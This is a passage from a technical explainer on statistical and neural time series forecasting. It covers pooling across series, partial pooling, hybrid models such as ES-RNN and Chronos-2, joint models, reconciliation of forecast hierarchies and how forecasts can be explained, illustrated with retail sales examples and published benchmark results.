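Two further results support their account of why pooling works. Local models usually fitted the past better than global ones but lost more accuracy on new data, which suggests overfitting. Splitting the M4 Monthly collection into ten random groups and fitting a linear model to each improved accuracy. Series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole collection, so the improvement must have come from having ten times as many coefficients.

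### How much of a network's advantage is pooling

Comparing a global network with a pooled linear model helps separate the effect of pooling from the effect of a more flexible function. On M1 Monthly, pooling without a network was enough to beat the local methods.

Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they simulated the data and knew how each series arose. One of their processes, the chaotic logistic map, is strongly non-linear. For each setting they generated 1,000 datasets and averaged the results. These are the MASE values for datasets of 100 series that all follow the same process:

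| Model | 60 points per series | 600 points per series |
|---|---|---|
| Local linear autoregression | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Pooled linear autoregression | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Best pooled non-linear model | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Pooling accounts for 0.08 of the total improvement of 0.14 with short series, but only 0.01 of 0.08 with long series, where the rest comes from the non-linear function. The best non-linear model was a recurrent network for the short series and boosted decision trees for the long ones.

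When the simulated process was linear, with three lags and 18 points per series, pooling accounted for the entire improvement. The local model with the correct number of lags scored 0.66, the pooled linear model 0.60 and the recurrent network 0.61.

Knowing the structure of the data can replace pooling. In another simulation, each value depended only on the value 12 months earlier, and each series had 24 points. A local autoregression with 12 lags scored 1.59, and a pooled one scored 1.05. A local model with only the twelfth lag scored 1.04, so knowing which lag mattered worked as well as using the other 99 series.

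Many published comparisons leave out the pooled linear model. Oliveira and Ramos (2023), in *Investigating the Accuracy of Autoregressive Recurrent Networks*, trained the recurrent network DeepAR on the 30,490 product-level series of the M5 data. Its MASE was 0.572, compared with 0.798 for ARIMA and 0.808 for ETS. MASE is a poor measure for series with so many zeros, but the network's RMSSE was still 16% lower than that of ETS. It is unknown how much of this improvement came from pooling, since the network also used a probability distribution suited to frequent zeros, which the local models did not have.

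In the same study, the neural network was simpler than the ARIMA models combined, as measured by the number of parameters. The network had 204,603, while the ARIMA models, with up to 16 each, could have had 487,840 in total.

### Where the argument falls short

The equivalence result does not show that training will find the right function. Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the proof gives no way to construct it. A lookup table from histories to forecasts would satisfy the proof, but a month later it would have no entries for the longer histories.

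A test on the full M4 collection shows the practical difficulty. It contains 100,000 series from many fields, with frequencies from hourly to yearly. Montero-Manso and Hyndman gave each global model 12 lags and forecast one step ahead:

| Model | MASE |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA, local | 0.762 |
| ETS, local | 0.764 |
| Linear model for all series | 0.928 |
| Linear model for each frequency | 0.856 |
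| Network for all series | 0.815 |
| Network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| Network for all series, with extra features | 0.760 |

A single network fitted to many series did 7% worse than ARIMA. Adding each series' frequency and statistics that summarise its behaviour as features made the network about as accurate as the local methods. This fits the theory, which requires the function's input to cover more of the history than the last 12 values.

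The bound concerns the average error, so pooling can reduce the average while making some forecasts much worse. If it lowers the error by 1 unit for 990 products and raises it by 50 for the other 10, the average still falls by 0.49. When both methods choose from the same functions, a local method has the better worst-case guarantee for any one series because it chooses the function that best fits that series. A retailer should therefore check the errors of its most important or unusual products separately.

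The bound also assumes that the series are independent. The same holidays, recessions and bad weather affect sales of products in the same shops, so 5,000 sales histories contain less information than 5,000 independent series. Montero-Manso and Hyndman accept that the guarantee for global models no longer holds when the series are heavily dependent, though the models may still forecast well.

### How similar the series need to be

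A simple case shows how similarity and length of history trade off. Suppose every series follows $y_t=\phi_iy_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and the coefficients $\phi_i$ vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of $\tau$. Estimating a coefficient from $n$ observations of one series adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the forecast error, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A shared coefficient estimated from thousands of series has almost no estimation error, but it is wrong for most of them. This adds $\tau^2$ times the variance of the series, which is about $1.33\sigma^2$. Pooling is better on average if

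$$n<\frac{0.75}{\tau^2}$$

The break-even point is 75 observations with $\tau=0.1$ and 19 with $\tau=0.2$. Series may therefore be similar enough to pool when they are short but not when they are long.

The simulations of Hewamalage and colleagues follow this pattern. They generated sets of 100 series from linear processes with three lags, either with the same coefficients for all series or with different ones for each. The MASE values are comparable within a column:

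| Model | Same coefficients, 18 points | Same coefficients, 180 points | Different coefficients, 180 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, 3 lags | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Pooled linear, 3 lags | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Best pooled recurrent network | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

With 180 points, pooling no longer helped even when all the series had the same coefficients, and it reduced accuracy when they differed. Raising the pooled linear model from 3 to 10 lags left its score at 0.86, probably because estimating a coefficient from a noisy history means dividing one sum of products by another. That calculation is non-linear, so a linear model cannot do it with any number of lags. The recurrent network recovered half of the lost accuracy. A function that matches the local models exists here too, but neither pooled method found it.

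The published version of the study, *Global models for time series forecasting* (2022), concludes that the effect of similarity depends on the amount of data, the complexity of the patterns and the complexity of the model. A retailer therefore can't decide whether to pool just by checking how alike its sales curves look.

### Splitting the series into groups

Between one model per series and one for all of them, a forecaster can fit a model to each group. Oliveira and Ramos split the M5 data by state, store, product category and department, and by combinations of these, and trained a separate DeepAR network for each group:

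| Grouping | Networks | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.572 | 0.782 |
| State | 3 | 0.564 | 0.781 |
| Department | 7 | 0.559 | 0.781 |
| State and department | 21 | 0.551 | 0.781 |
| Store and department | 70 | 0.554 | 0.784 |

The best grouping lowered MASE by 3.6% and barely changed RMSSE. With 70 groups, some networks trained on only 149 series, and RMSSE was slightly worse than with a single network. The gain in MASE is uncertain because the test covered only one 28-day period and each network was tuned separately. Averaging the forecasts from all the groupings gave the lowest RMSSE, 0.776.

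Series can also be grouped using the data itself, commonly by computing features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and putting series with similar features together. But series with similar features do not necessarily need the same forecasting function. *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models* (López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar, 2023) groups series by forecast accuracy instead. Its algorithm starts with random groups and fits a global model to each. It then moves every series to the group whose model forecasts it best on held-out data, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

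In simulations and on real data, this method generally forecast better than either local models or a single global model. It works less well when the series don't form distinct groups. Local models did about as well when the processes were simple and the series moderately long.

Any method that assigns each series to one group can choose the wrong group. Godahewa and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the clustering with different numbers of groups or different random starts. Each time, they fit a global model to each group, and they then average all the forecasts for a series. They also tested an "ensemble of specialists", in which several models start with random sets of series and then train mainly on those they forecast best. The final forecast for a series combines the models that suit it. On eight public datasets, their clustered ensembles were significantly more accurate than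 single global models and local methods. Part of this gain may come from averaging, which often improves forecasts even without clustering.

### Electricity load

Electricity grids have long hourly records, so they test pooling where local models have plenty of data. Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025), in *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, forecast the load in 42 areas of Alberta one hour ahead. They trained on data from 2011 to 2022, about 105,000 hours per area, and tested on 2023. The errors are average absolute errors as a percentage of each area's maximum load:

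| Model | Local | Global | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.15 |
| XGBoost | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| LightGBM | 2.35 | 2.28 | 2.27 |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. With so much data, local ridge regression has almost no estimation error for pooling to remove, and a shared set of coefficients fits each area slightly worse. Grouping areas with similar local coefficients recovered most of the lost accuracy. Pooling improved XGBoost and LightGBM, which are based on decision trees, but both remained less accurate than local ridge regression.

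Ahmadi and colleagues argue that pooling data across areas helps tree models when conditions change, because these models cannot forecast values beyond the range of their training data and data from other areas extends that range. Their results support this only weakly. Pooling reduced LightGBM's error by 4.9% in stable areas but by 2.1% in areas whose load patterns had shifted, for example because of wildfires or the pandemic. It reduced XGBoost's error by 4.7% and 0.4%, respectively.

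A forecaster can also share some parts of a model across series and fit others to each series. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* for MISO, which operates the transmission grid in parts of 15 US states. Their model sums several components. All series share the small neural networks for recent load and forecast temperature, because networks this flexible could easily overfit a single series. The trend and seasonal pattern have few parameters, so they are fitted separately for each series.

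For day-ahead forecasts of 37 utilities, this model had a MASE of 0.58, scaled by the error of a seasonal naive forecast. A global XGBoost model scored 0.59 and local ARIMA 0.77. But a local method that averages the outcomes of similar past situations scored 0.61, so most of the improvement over ARIMA did not require pooling. For the more than 100 individual nodes of one utility, where loads are more erratic, Triebe and colleagues also tried separate models for groups of similar nodes. They used only three groups so that each model would have enough series to prevent overfitting.

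## Partial pooling, hybrids and joint forecasts

Statistical models can share information across series. A statistician can add an equation for how the parameters vary from product to product and then estimate all the products together. But forecasting software usually fits exponential smoothing and ARIMA to one series at a time, which has encouraged the belief that statistical models cannot share information. For example, Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* that traditional state-space models cannot infer shared patterns because each series is fitted separately.

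### Shrinkage towards a group mean

Partial pooling gives each series its own parameters but draws them towards values shared by a group. Suppose the monthly sales of each product in a group scatter around a constant mean with a noise variance of $\sigma^2=16$. The product means themselves vary around a group mean of $\mu=12$ with a variance of $\tau^2=4$. If a product has averaged $\bar y$ over $n$ months, the best estimate of its true mean is

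$$\hat\mu=w\bar y+(1-w)\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

For a product that has averaged 20 over 4 months, $\sigma^2/n$ is 4, the weight is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the estimate is 16. With 36 months, the weight rises to 0.9 and the estimate to 19.2. The weight has the same form as the gain in the Kalman filter, with the variance between products in place of the level's variance.

The expected squared error of the estimated mean, averaged over all products in the group, shows the benefit:

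| Months of sales | Product's own average | Group mean | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.44 | 4 | 0.40 |

At four months, the purely local and fully pooled estimates are equally good, and partial pooling has half the error of either. Partial pooling shifts weight from the group to the product as sales accumulate, so the retailer doesn't have to choose between the two estimates.

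Partial pooling can still make the estimate for an individual product worse. If a product's true mean is 20, the partially pooled estimate from four months has an expected squared error of 17, against 4 for the product's own average. Under the assumed variances such products are very rare, and even a four-month average of 20 or more should occur for only about one product in 430. If such averages are much more common, the group probably mixes different kinds of product, or the product means follow a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. A model that assumes a heavy-tailed distribution pulls the estimates for outlying products less strongly toward the group mean.

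The group values must also be estimated from the data. When every product has four months of sales, the product averages should have a variance of $\tau^2+4$, so an observed variance of 8 gives an estimate of 4 for $\tau^2$. But with only five products, the observed variance has a standard error of about 5.7, and the estimate of $\tau^2$ could easily be zero. A Bayesian model handles this by giving $\tau^2$ a prior distribution.

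### Seasonal patterns for a product group

The same formula works for a December peak. Suppose umbrellas as a group sell 30% above their usual level in December, the true effect varies between products with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and noise in a single December has a standard deviation of 20 points. One model sold 60% above its usual level in its only December. The weight on its own figure is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, so the estimated effect is 36%. If its usual level is 40 a month, the December forecast is 54 umbrellas, whereas its own history alone would give 64. After four Decembers that average 60% above the usual level, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 45%.

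Pooling products can give a precise estimate of the group effect even when each product has little history. If 200 products have one December of data each and their errors are independent, the standard error of the group effect is 1.6 points. But a very wet December would raise sales of every umbrella, and adding more products would not average that out.

A hierarchical model can also pool smoothing parameters. A short series provides little information about its own $\alpha$, so the model pulls the estimate towards the group's typical value.

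### ES-RNN

Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes ES-RNN, which won the M4 forecasting competition. It keeps a level and seasonal factors for each series and trains one recurrent network to forecast what remains. For data with one seasonal cycle of $m$ periods, the level and factors follow

$$\ell_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+m}=\beta\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)s_t$$

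These are the Holt-Winters equations with multiplicative seasonality but no trend. Suppose umbrella sales have a level of 100 and a December factor of 1.3, and 143 umbrellas sell in December. Dividing 143 by 1.3 gives 110, so with $\alpha=0.5$ the level rises to 105. With $\beta=0.2$, the factor for the following December becomes 1.31.

The network's input is a window of recent sales. The method divides each month by the latest level and by that month's seasonal factor, then takes logarithms, so a product selling at its usual rate gives values near zero whether it sells 30 units or 2,000. The network outputs a number $g_j$ for each future month $j$, and the forecast puts the level and season back:

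$$\hat y_{T+j}=e^{g_j}\,\ell_T\,s_{T+j}$$

If $g_1$ is 0.02 and the January factor is 0.9, the January forecast is 1.02 × 105 × 0.9 = 96. The network supplies the trend, which does not have to be a straight line.

For a monthly series, gradient descent fits the network's weights together with 14 parameters specific to that series, which are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and 12 starting seasonal factors. The usual alternative is to remove seasonality before training the network. Smyl objects that such a decomposition is likely to be worst near the end of the series, where the forecast begins. In earlier work with a separate decomposition, Smyl's networks had failed to beat statistical methods on the monthly series of the M3 competition. This result is consistent with the argument for joint fitting but doesn't isolate its effect, because ES-RNN also differed from the earlier networks in other ways.

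In ES-RNN, each product's smoothing parameters and seasonal factors are fitted using only that product's errors, while the network's weights are trained on thousands of series. The model therefore shares information across products about how trends continue, but not about when seasonal peaks occur. An umbrella with eight months of sales, none of them in December, would have no data for estimating its December factor, and the model does not pull that factor towards those of other umbrellas.

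In the local part of the model, Smyl added a penalty for abrupt changes in the level's growth rate, because a jagged level led the network to fit spurious seasonal patterns. Smyl suggests that the method might not have won without this penalty. Forecasts of daily and weekly series were disappointing. Smyl later found that the local smoothing parameters for these series were still changing when training ended, and that a learning rate three times as high for these parameters made the forecasts as accurate as the best benchmarks.

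Averaging also contributed, as each published forecast was the average of forecasts from several independent training runs and from the last few passes through the data within each run. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly series, Smyl used the "ensemble of specialists" that Godahewa and colleagues later tested.

### Deep state-space models

Rangapuram and colleagues use the shared network for a different job: setting the parameters of each product's state-space model. The network's inputs are covariates such as the product's category, its price and the day of the week. Its outputs are the starting states and their uncertainty, the size of the random steps in the states, and the noise variance. A Kalman filter then runs through the product's own sales with these parameters and computes their likelihood. Training chooses the network's weights, $\Phi$, to maximise the total over all products:

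$$\sum_i\log p\left(y^{(i)}_{1:T_i}\mid\Theta^{(i)}_{1:T_i}\right),\qquad \Theta^{(i)}_t=\Psi\left(x^{(i)}_{1:t},\Phi\right)$$

Here $\Theta^{(i)}_t$ stands for the parameters of product $i$ at time $t$, and $\Psi$ is the network applied to the covariates up to that time.

The network does not take past sales as input. It might learn from all the umbrellas that their noise variance is about 8 and their state variance about 4. The filter would then use those values to estimate a level of 104 from one umbrella's sales of 108.

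This comes close to partial pooling. The network supplies a starting level and seasonal pattern, with a stated uncertainty, and the filter corrects them as the product's own sales arrive. In the simple hierarchical model, every product starts from the same group mean. Here the starting point depends on the covariates, so a new umbrella can begin with a December peak. This requires informative covariates. In tests on electricity and traffic data, Rangapuram and colleagues also gave the network each series' index, which could not help with a series absent from training.

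A simulation tested whether the network finds the right parameters. Five groups of daily series had different weekly patterns, and the network received four weeks of each series and a group label. The estimates improved as the number of series per group rose from 20 to 140. The weekly patterns were easy to recover, but the noise variance was among the hardest parameters to estimate, and errors in it directly affect the prediction intervals.

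Keeping the Kalman filter lets the model still handle missing months and produce prediction intervals for a quarter's total. But the published model assumes normal errors, so it is poorly suited to slow-moving products.

The three approaches differ in where each component comes from:

| Component | Partially pooled smoothing | ES-RNN | Deep state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Own sales, drawn towards the group | Own sales | Start from the shared network, then own sales |
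| Seasonal pattern | Own sales, drawn towards the group | Own sales | Start from the shared network, then own sales |
| Smoothing parameters or variances | Own sales, drawn towards the group | Own sales | Shared network |
| Trend | Own sales, drawn towards the group | Shared network | A growth state, with settings from the shared network |

### Vector autoregression

In all three, raincoat sales can help set shared parameters when the model is fitted. But once those parameters are fixed, a jump in raincoat sales this month does not change the umbrella forecast. Rangapuram and colleagues acknowledge that their model shares patterns across series but cannot represent correlations between them. Using other series' current values in a forecast requires a joint model.

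The classical joint model is the vector autoregression, or VAR. It predicts each series from the recent past of every series:

$$\mathbf y_t=\mathbf v+A_1\mathbf y_{t-1}+\dots+A_L\mathbf y_{t-L}+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_t$$

With $p$ series, $\mathbf y_t$ is a list of $p$ values and each $A_i$ is a $p\times p$ table of coefficients, so the model has $p^2L$ coefficients. For 100 products and 2 lags, it has 20,000, whereas separate autoregressions would have 200 in total and a pooled one would have 2. Each equation has 200 coefficients and a constant, but five years of monthly data provide only 58 usable observations to estimate them, so infinitely many sets of values fit the past perfectly.

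Chen and Wang review ways to restrict the model. The LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients, sets many of them to exactly zero. This works if each product depends on only a few others. A Bayesian VAR shrinks the coefficients towards values chosen in advance, and can shrink those on other series' lags and on distant lags more strongly than those on a series' own recent lags.

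Some series drift individually but keep a stable relation to one another. Suppose a petrol station normally charges 40 cents a litre more than the wholesale price, and the gap is now 50 cents. An error-correction model, a form of VAR, might forecast that the station will cut its price by a fifth of the excess, or 2 cents. A model fitted only to price changes misses this correction, because the changes don't show how large the gap is. Chen and Wang warn that neural forecasters can miss it too if their preprocessing discards the levels.

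### Common factors and correlated levels

A dynamic factor model replaces the thousands of direct links with a few unobserved common influences:

$$y_{i,t}=\lambda_if_t+e_{i,t}$$

The factor $f_t$ evolves over time, $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity of series $i$ to it, and $e_{i,t}$ is the part specific to that series. A factor that reflects wet weather might have a positive $\lambda$ for umbrellas and raincoats and a negative one for sunscreen. With two factors, 100 series need 200 sensitivities, and modelling the factors as a VAR with two lags adds only 8 coefficients. The method relies on the common influences being strong and the series-specific parts being only weakly related to each other.

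A multivariate structural model keeps a separate level for each series but lets the random steps in the levels be correlated. Suppose the estimated levels of umbrella and raincoat sales are both 100, each with a variance of 8, and the covariance between the two is 6. The noise variances are 8 and the noise is independent. If umbrella sales come to 108, a separate model moves the umbrella level to 104. The joint model's estimate also depends on raincoats:

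| Raincoat sales | New umbrella level |
|---|---|
| 100, as forecast | 103.3 |
| 108 | 105.1 |
| 92 | 101.6 |

A rise in both products is more likely to last than a rise in one. If the shop lost its umbrella records for the month but sold 108 raincoats, the model would still raise its estimate of the umbrella level to 103. The model needs restrictions when there are many series, because two full covariance tables for 100 series contain 10,100 distinct numbers.

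### Attention across series

Neural forecasters can avoid estimating a coefficient for each pair of series. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) describe a pretrained forecaster from Amazon with 120 million parameters. Like TimesFM-3, it alternates attention along time with attention across series. The same weights work for groups of any size, and the network computes the strength of each connection between series from the histories it receives. Adding a series therefore adds no parameters, although it increases computation.

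The user assigns each series a group label. A group can hold one series, several related ones, or a series and its covariates. According to the original report, *Chronos-2* (2025), the network turns the labels into a mask that blocks attention between groups. The network adds no information about position within a group, because the series in a group have no natural order.

Real collections of related series are scarce, so Ansari and colleagues trained these connections on synthetic data. They generated separate series and mixed them, either at the same time step or with delays. They drew random VARs for some of the delayed links, so the training data included many examples of the classical model. To forecast well across all of them, the network had to infer from each history which series mattered.

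Attention across series makes it hard to separate sharing patterns from using current values. When Ansari and colleagues grouped separate series from benchmarks with no covariates, accuracy still improved, particularly on a benchmark with short histories. They suggest that the network retrieves useful patterns from the other series, similar to those a global model would learn in training.

Consumer prices are a harder test because the histories are short and simple methods do well. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of the German consumer price index for 2021 to 2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each component separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ETS and ARIMA. When it forecast all the components in each broad category, such as food, together, its errors were lower than those of either method on most components, both 3 and 12 months ahead.

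### Gains from covariates and from joint modelling

These successes may not be typical. In fev-bench, the collection of 100 forecasting tasks, Shchur and colleagues ran the same pretrained forecasters with and without each kind of extra information. Their skill score is the average percentage by which a model's quantile loss falls below that of the seasonal naive forecast:

| Added information | Tasks | Model | Score without | Score with |
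|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint modelling | 35 | Chronos-2 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Joint modelling | 35 | Toto-1.0 | 54.1% | 54.7% |
| Covariates | 42 | Chronos-2 | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Covariates | 42 | TabPFN-TS | 34.1% | 42.5% |

Toto-1.0 is the predecessor of Datadog's Toto 2.0, and TabPFN-TS adapts a network pretrained on tables of data. Joint modelling lowered Chronos-2's remaining loss by 1.3%, and covariates lowered it by 10.3%. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show what each kind of information would add to the same forecast. Averages over tasks can also hide large gains on a few of them.

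A plausible reason for the difference is that related series contain overlapping information. If wet weather has raised sales of both umbrellas and raincoats, the umbrella history already reflects most of the rise, so the raincoat history adds little. A promotion planned for next week, by contrast, may not be reflected in any history. Joint modelling should therefore help most when a series is short or noisy, or when one series reliably moves before another.

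Covariates can greatly improve predictions of river flow. Ansari and colleagues simulated the flow in 1,582 German river catchments and measured accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a constant forecast equal to the average flow. Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather data, well below the 0.90 of neural networks trained on these catchments. These simulations take the weather as given, but a true forecast would also be affected by errors in the weather forecast.

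### Related series as worked examples

A pretrained forecaster can also receive related series as examples, much as a language model can be shown a few solved problems before a new one. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes a version of Google's TimesFM that works this way. To forecast sales of a new sunscreen, a shop would supply the sunscreen's short sales history along with past sales of other products, and the network's weights would stay fixed.

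The examples follow one another in a single long input, so two rising series placed end to end would look like one series that climbs, drops and climbs again. Google's researchers therefore put a special marker after each example and continued training the network on inputs of this form. Each training input held 50 examples, drawn either from one long series or from different series in the same dataset (Das, Faw and colleagues, 2024, *In-Context Fine-Tuning for Time-Series Foundation Models*).

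This method can take its examples from any earlier period, whereas attention across series matches the series by date. The examples therefore mainly show what typically follows a given pattern, which makes the method more like pooling than a VAR.

Sen and Zhou report that the examples made forecasts 6.8% more accurate than those of the original TimesFM on 23 datasets that the network had not seen in training. This matched the accuracy of fine-tuning the original separately on each dataset. In the 2024 version of the work, which used 18 datasets, the new method was about 3% more accurate than full fine-tuning. The new method did better on small datasets, where fine-tuning can overwrite what the network learned earlier, and worse on large ones such as Australian electricity demand. It took 4 minutes to forecast all 18 datasets, while even fine-tuning that left most of the weights unchanged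 took 115 minutes.

Because 50 examples contain far more data than one history, Das and colleagues tested whether the longer input explained the gain. They trained a TimesFM that accepted 2,048 points of a single series instead of 512, and its error was only 1% lower than the original's. Four examples with about the same total length lowered the original's error by 3%, and 50 examples lowered it by 7%. Many series in these datasets are short, so a longer window would have been mostly padding, whereas examples from other series could fill it.

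*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (Saha and Shmakov, 2026) extends the idea with a model built at Walmart. Each example consists of a history and its continuation, separated by markers. In some training cases, the same history has different correct answers depending on the examples, so the network must use the examples to answer correctly.

### Making forecasts add up

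A retailer needs forecasts for each product, each store and the whole chain, but forecasts made separately rarely add up. Suppose the forecasts for next month are 104 umbrellas, 100 raincoats and 219 items of rainwear in total. The parts sum to 204, 15 less than the forecast total. The simplest remedy, called bottom-up forecasting, is to discard the forecast of the total and use 204. This wastes information, because a total is often smoother and easier to forecast than its parts.

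Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts together. As Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues explain in *Forecasting hierarchical (and grouped) time series*, the forecaster first ignores the constraint and forecasts every series independently. A summing matrix $S$, made of ones and zeros, then records which parts belong to which totals. The least-squares version finds the consistent set of forecasts closest to the original ones:

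$$\tilde{\mathbf y}=S(S^{\top}S)^{-1}S^{\top}\hat{\mathbf y}$$

In the rainwear example, it spreads the gap of 15 equally, giving 109 umbrellas, 105 raincoats and a total of 214. A better rule makes larger adjustments to less reliable forecasts. If the error variances are 16 for umbrellas, 4 for raincoats and 40 for the total, the adjustments are +4, +1 and −10, and the forecasts become 108, 101 and 209. The ideal rule would also use the correlations between the errors, but these are hard to estimate when there are many series, such as the 555 in Australian tourism data split by region and purpose of travel.

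The method uses only the forecasts and the way the series add up, so it works the same way whether the forecasts come from ETS, a neural network or a mixture of the two. It also gives local models another way to share information. For example, the forecast from a model fitted only to umbrella sales shifts in response to a forecast of total rainwear sales.

Reconciliation can improve forecasts of even a single series. Athanasopoulos and colleagues added up monthly series into blocks of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months, forecast each version with ETS and reconciled the results. This combines the clear trend in yearly totals with the seasonal pattern in monthly values. On the 1,428 monthly series of the M3 competition, the average error over all block lengths, measured as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome, fell from 10.40% to 9.48%. The error of the monthly forecasts fell from 12.85%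 to 12.30%. The results depend on the reconciliation rule, however. On quarterly series, the least-squares version raised the error of the quarterly forecasts from 9.84% to 10.28%.

When a neural network forecasts totals and their parts together, the forecasts come closer to adding up, even before any adjustment. Ansari and colleagues tested this with Chronos-2, without specifying which series were totals. On the 555 tourism series, the average gap between its direct forecasts of the totals and the sums of its forecasts for the parts was 15.2% when it forecast each series separately and 4.4% when it forecast them together. On a smaller quarterly set of 89 series, the gap fell from 3.8% to 2.0%.

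A retailer still needs to close the remaining gap, so Ansari and colleagues applied a bottom-up adjustment. The adjusted Chronos-2 forecasts had a lower median quantile loss than ETS and ARIMA forecasts with the same adjustment, and than those of a network trained specifically to produce consistent forecasts. But in the M3 test, bottom-up adjustment improved the monthly ETS results far less than the other rules did, lowering the average error only to 10.21%. A better form of reconciliation might therefore have brought ETS and ARIMA closer to Chronos-2, and might also have improved Chronos-2's own results.

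## What can be explained about a forecast

A planner who receives a forecast of 115 umbrellas may want to know which components add up to that number, how much each past month counted, and how the forecast would change if the data were different. If the shop then sells 131, the planner will also want to know why the forecast was too low. With any given method, the planner may be able to answer some of these questions well and others hardly at all, so simply calling the method "interpretable" or a "black box" tells the planner little.

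### An ETS forecast taken apart

Suppose an additive ETS model has a level of 120, growth of 1.5 a month and a seasonal effect of −8 for the month after next. The forecast for that month is 120 + 2 × 1.5 − 8 = 115.

The smoothing parameters determine the weights on past months. In simple exponential smoothing, the weights fall geometrically as the months get older, but a growth term changes this pattern. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, and ignoring seasonality, the weights in a forecast two months ahead are 0.70, 0.38, 0.18, 0.06, 0.00 and −0.03, starting with the latest month. The weights turn negative for older months because high sales long ago imply slower growth since.

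The same parameters show how the forecast responds to the data. If the shop had sold 10 more umbrellas in the latest month, the level would be 5 higher and the growth 1 higher, so the forecast would rise by 5 + 2 × 1 = 7. As long as the parameters stay fixed, the rise is the same for any sales history. The calculation can also expose a bad model. With a seasonal smoothing parameter of 0.2, the same 10 umbrellas would raise the forecast for this month next year by 10 × (0.5 + 12 × 0.1 + 0.2) = 19. Few planners would accept such a large rise. A damped trend with $\phi=0.8$ would reduce it to about 11.

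When sales come to 131, the forecast is off by 16. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, errors in forecasts two months ahead have a standard deviation of 4.7, so an error this large is very unlikely under the model. A single error doesn't show what caused it, but a pattern in many errors may. The one-step errors of an adequate model are uncorrelated, and with 60 errors, the correlation between those a year apart should usually lie within ±0.25. A correlation of 0.4 suggests that the model doesn't capture part of the yearly pattern. The Ljung–Box test checks several such correlations at once. Errors that are large mainly in promotion months suggest a missing covariate.

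### Limits of readable statistical models

ARIMA has as few parameters as ETS, but they are harder to interpret. Suppose a model forecasts next month's umbrella sales as 1.2 times this month's minus 0.5 times last month's, with sales measured from their mean. If this month's sales are 10 umbrellas above forecast, the forecasts for the following four months rise by 12, 9.4, 5.3 and 1.6. The −0.5 does not mean that a good month lowers sales two months later, because the effect through the first coefficient outweighs the effect through the second. Coefficients can also cancel each other, as in an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with $\phi=0.5$ and $\theta=-0.5$, which gives the same forecasts as a random walk with no coefficients.

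Decompositions aren't unique. Adding 5 to the level and subtracting 5 from all twelve seasonal effects leaves every forecast unchanged, and software avoids this ambiguity by making the effects sum to zero. Deciding which component should absorb a change is harder. After six months of rising sales, one model's decomposition may show steady growth and another's a series of upward shifts in the level. Both models may fit the data about equally well and produce similar forecasts for next month, but the planner would get a different explanation from each.

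Automatic model selection makes the explanation of a forecast less stable. If a model with growth has an AICc only 0.2 lower than one without it, one more month of data can reverse their ranking. A planner who learned in March that sales grow by 1.5 a month would then find no growth in April's model.

Averaging ETS and ARIMA forecasts often improves accuracy, but the result cannot easily be split into a level and a seasonal effect because the ARIMA model has neither. If both models are linear, a forecaster can still average the weights they give to past months. Reconciliation makes the umbrella forecast even harder to explain, because it then also depends on a forecast of total rainwear sales, which is not part of the umbrella model.

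Finally, the components of a forecast describe patterns in a series without identifying their causes. The seasonal effect of −8 shows that sales have been lower in that month, perhaps because of dry weather or because the shop moves its umbrellas to the back. A manager can't use it to predict how a display by the entrance would affect sales. Chen and Wang make the same distinction for vector autoregressions. A Granger test shows whether the history of one series improves the forecast of another, but a positive result doesn't measure the effect of an intervention. To estimate the effects of a price rise, an economist needs further assumptions about which series moved first, because the errors in the different equations are usually correlated.

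### Networks with readable parts

Some networks are designed to split a forecast into components such as trend and seasonality. The interpretable version of N-BEATS limits its trend blocks to low-degree polynomials and its seasonal blocks to sine and cosine waves. A trend block might output the coefficients 120 and 1.5, which define a straight line, and a seasonal block might output the heights of a few waves. The forecast is the sum of these curves, so a planner can read its components as easily as those of an ETS model. But the coefficients come from many ordinary network layers, so the planner cannot trace the slope of 1.5 back to past sales through a smoothing parameter, as in an ETS model.

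The weights that the Temporal Fusion Transformer gives to covariates are harder to interpret. Weights of 0.5 for price, 0.3 for promotions and 0.2 for holidays suggest that the network relies most on price, but they don't show whether a higher price raises or lowers the forecast, or by how much. The model also runs several attention calculations in parallel on the same values, so that a user can average their weights into one number per past date.

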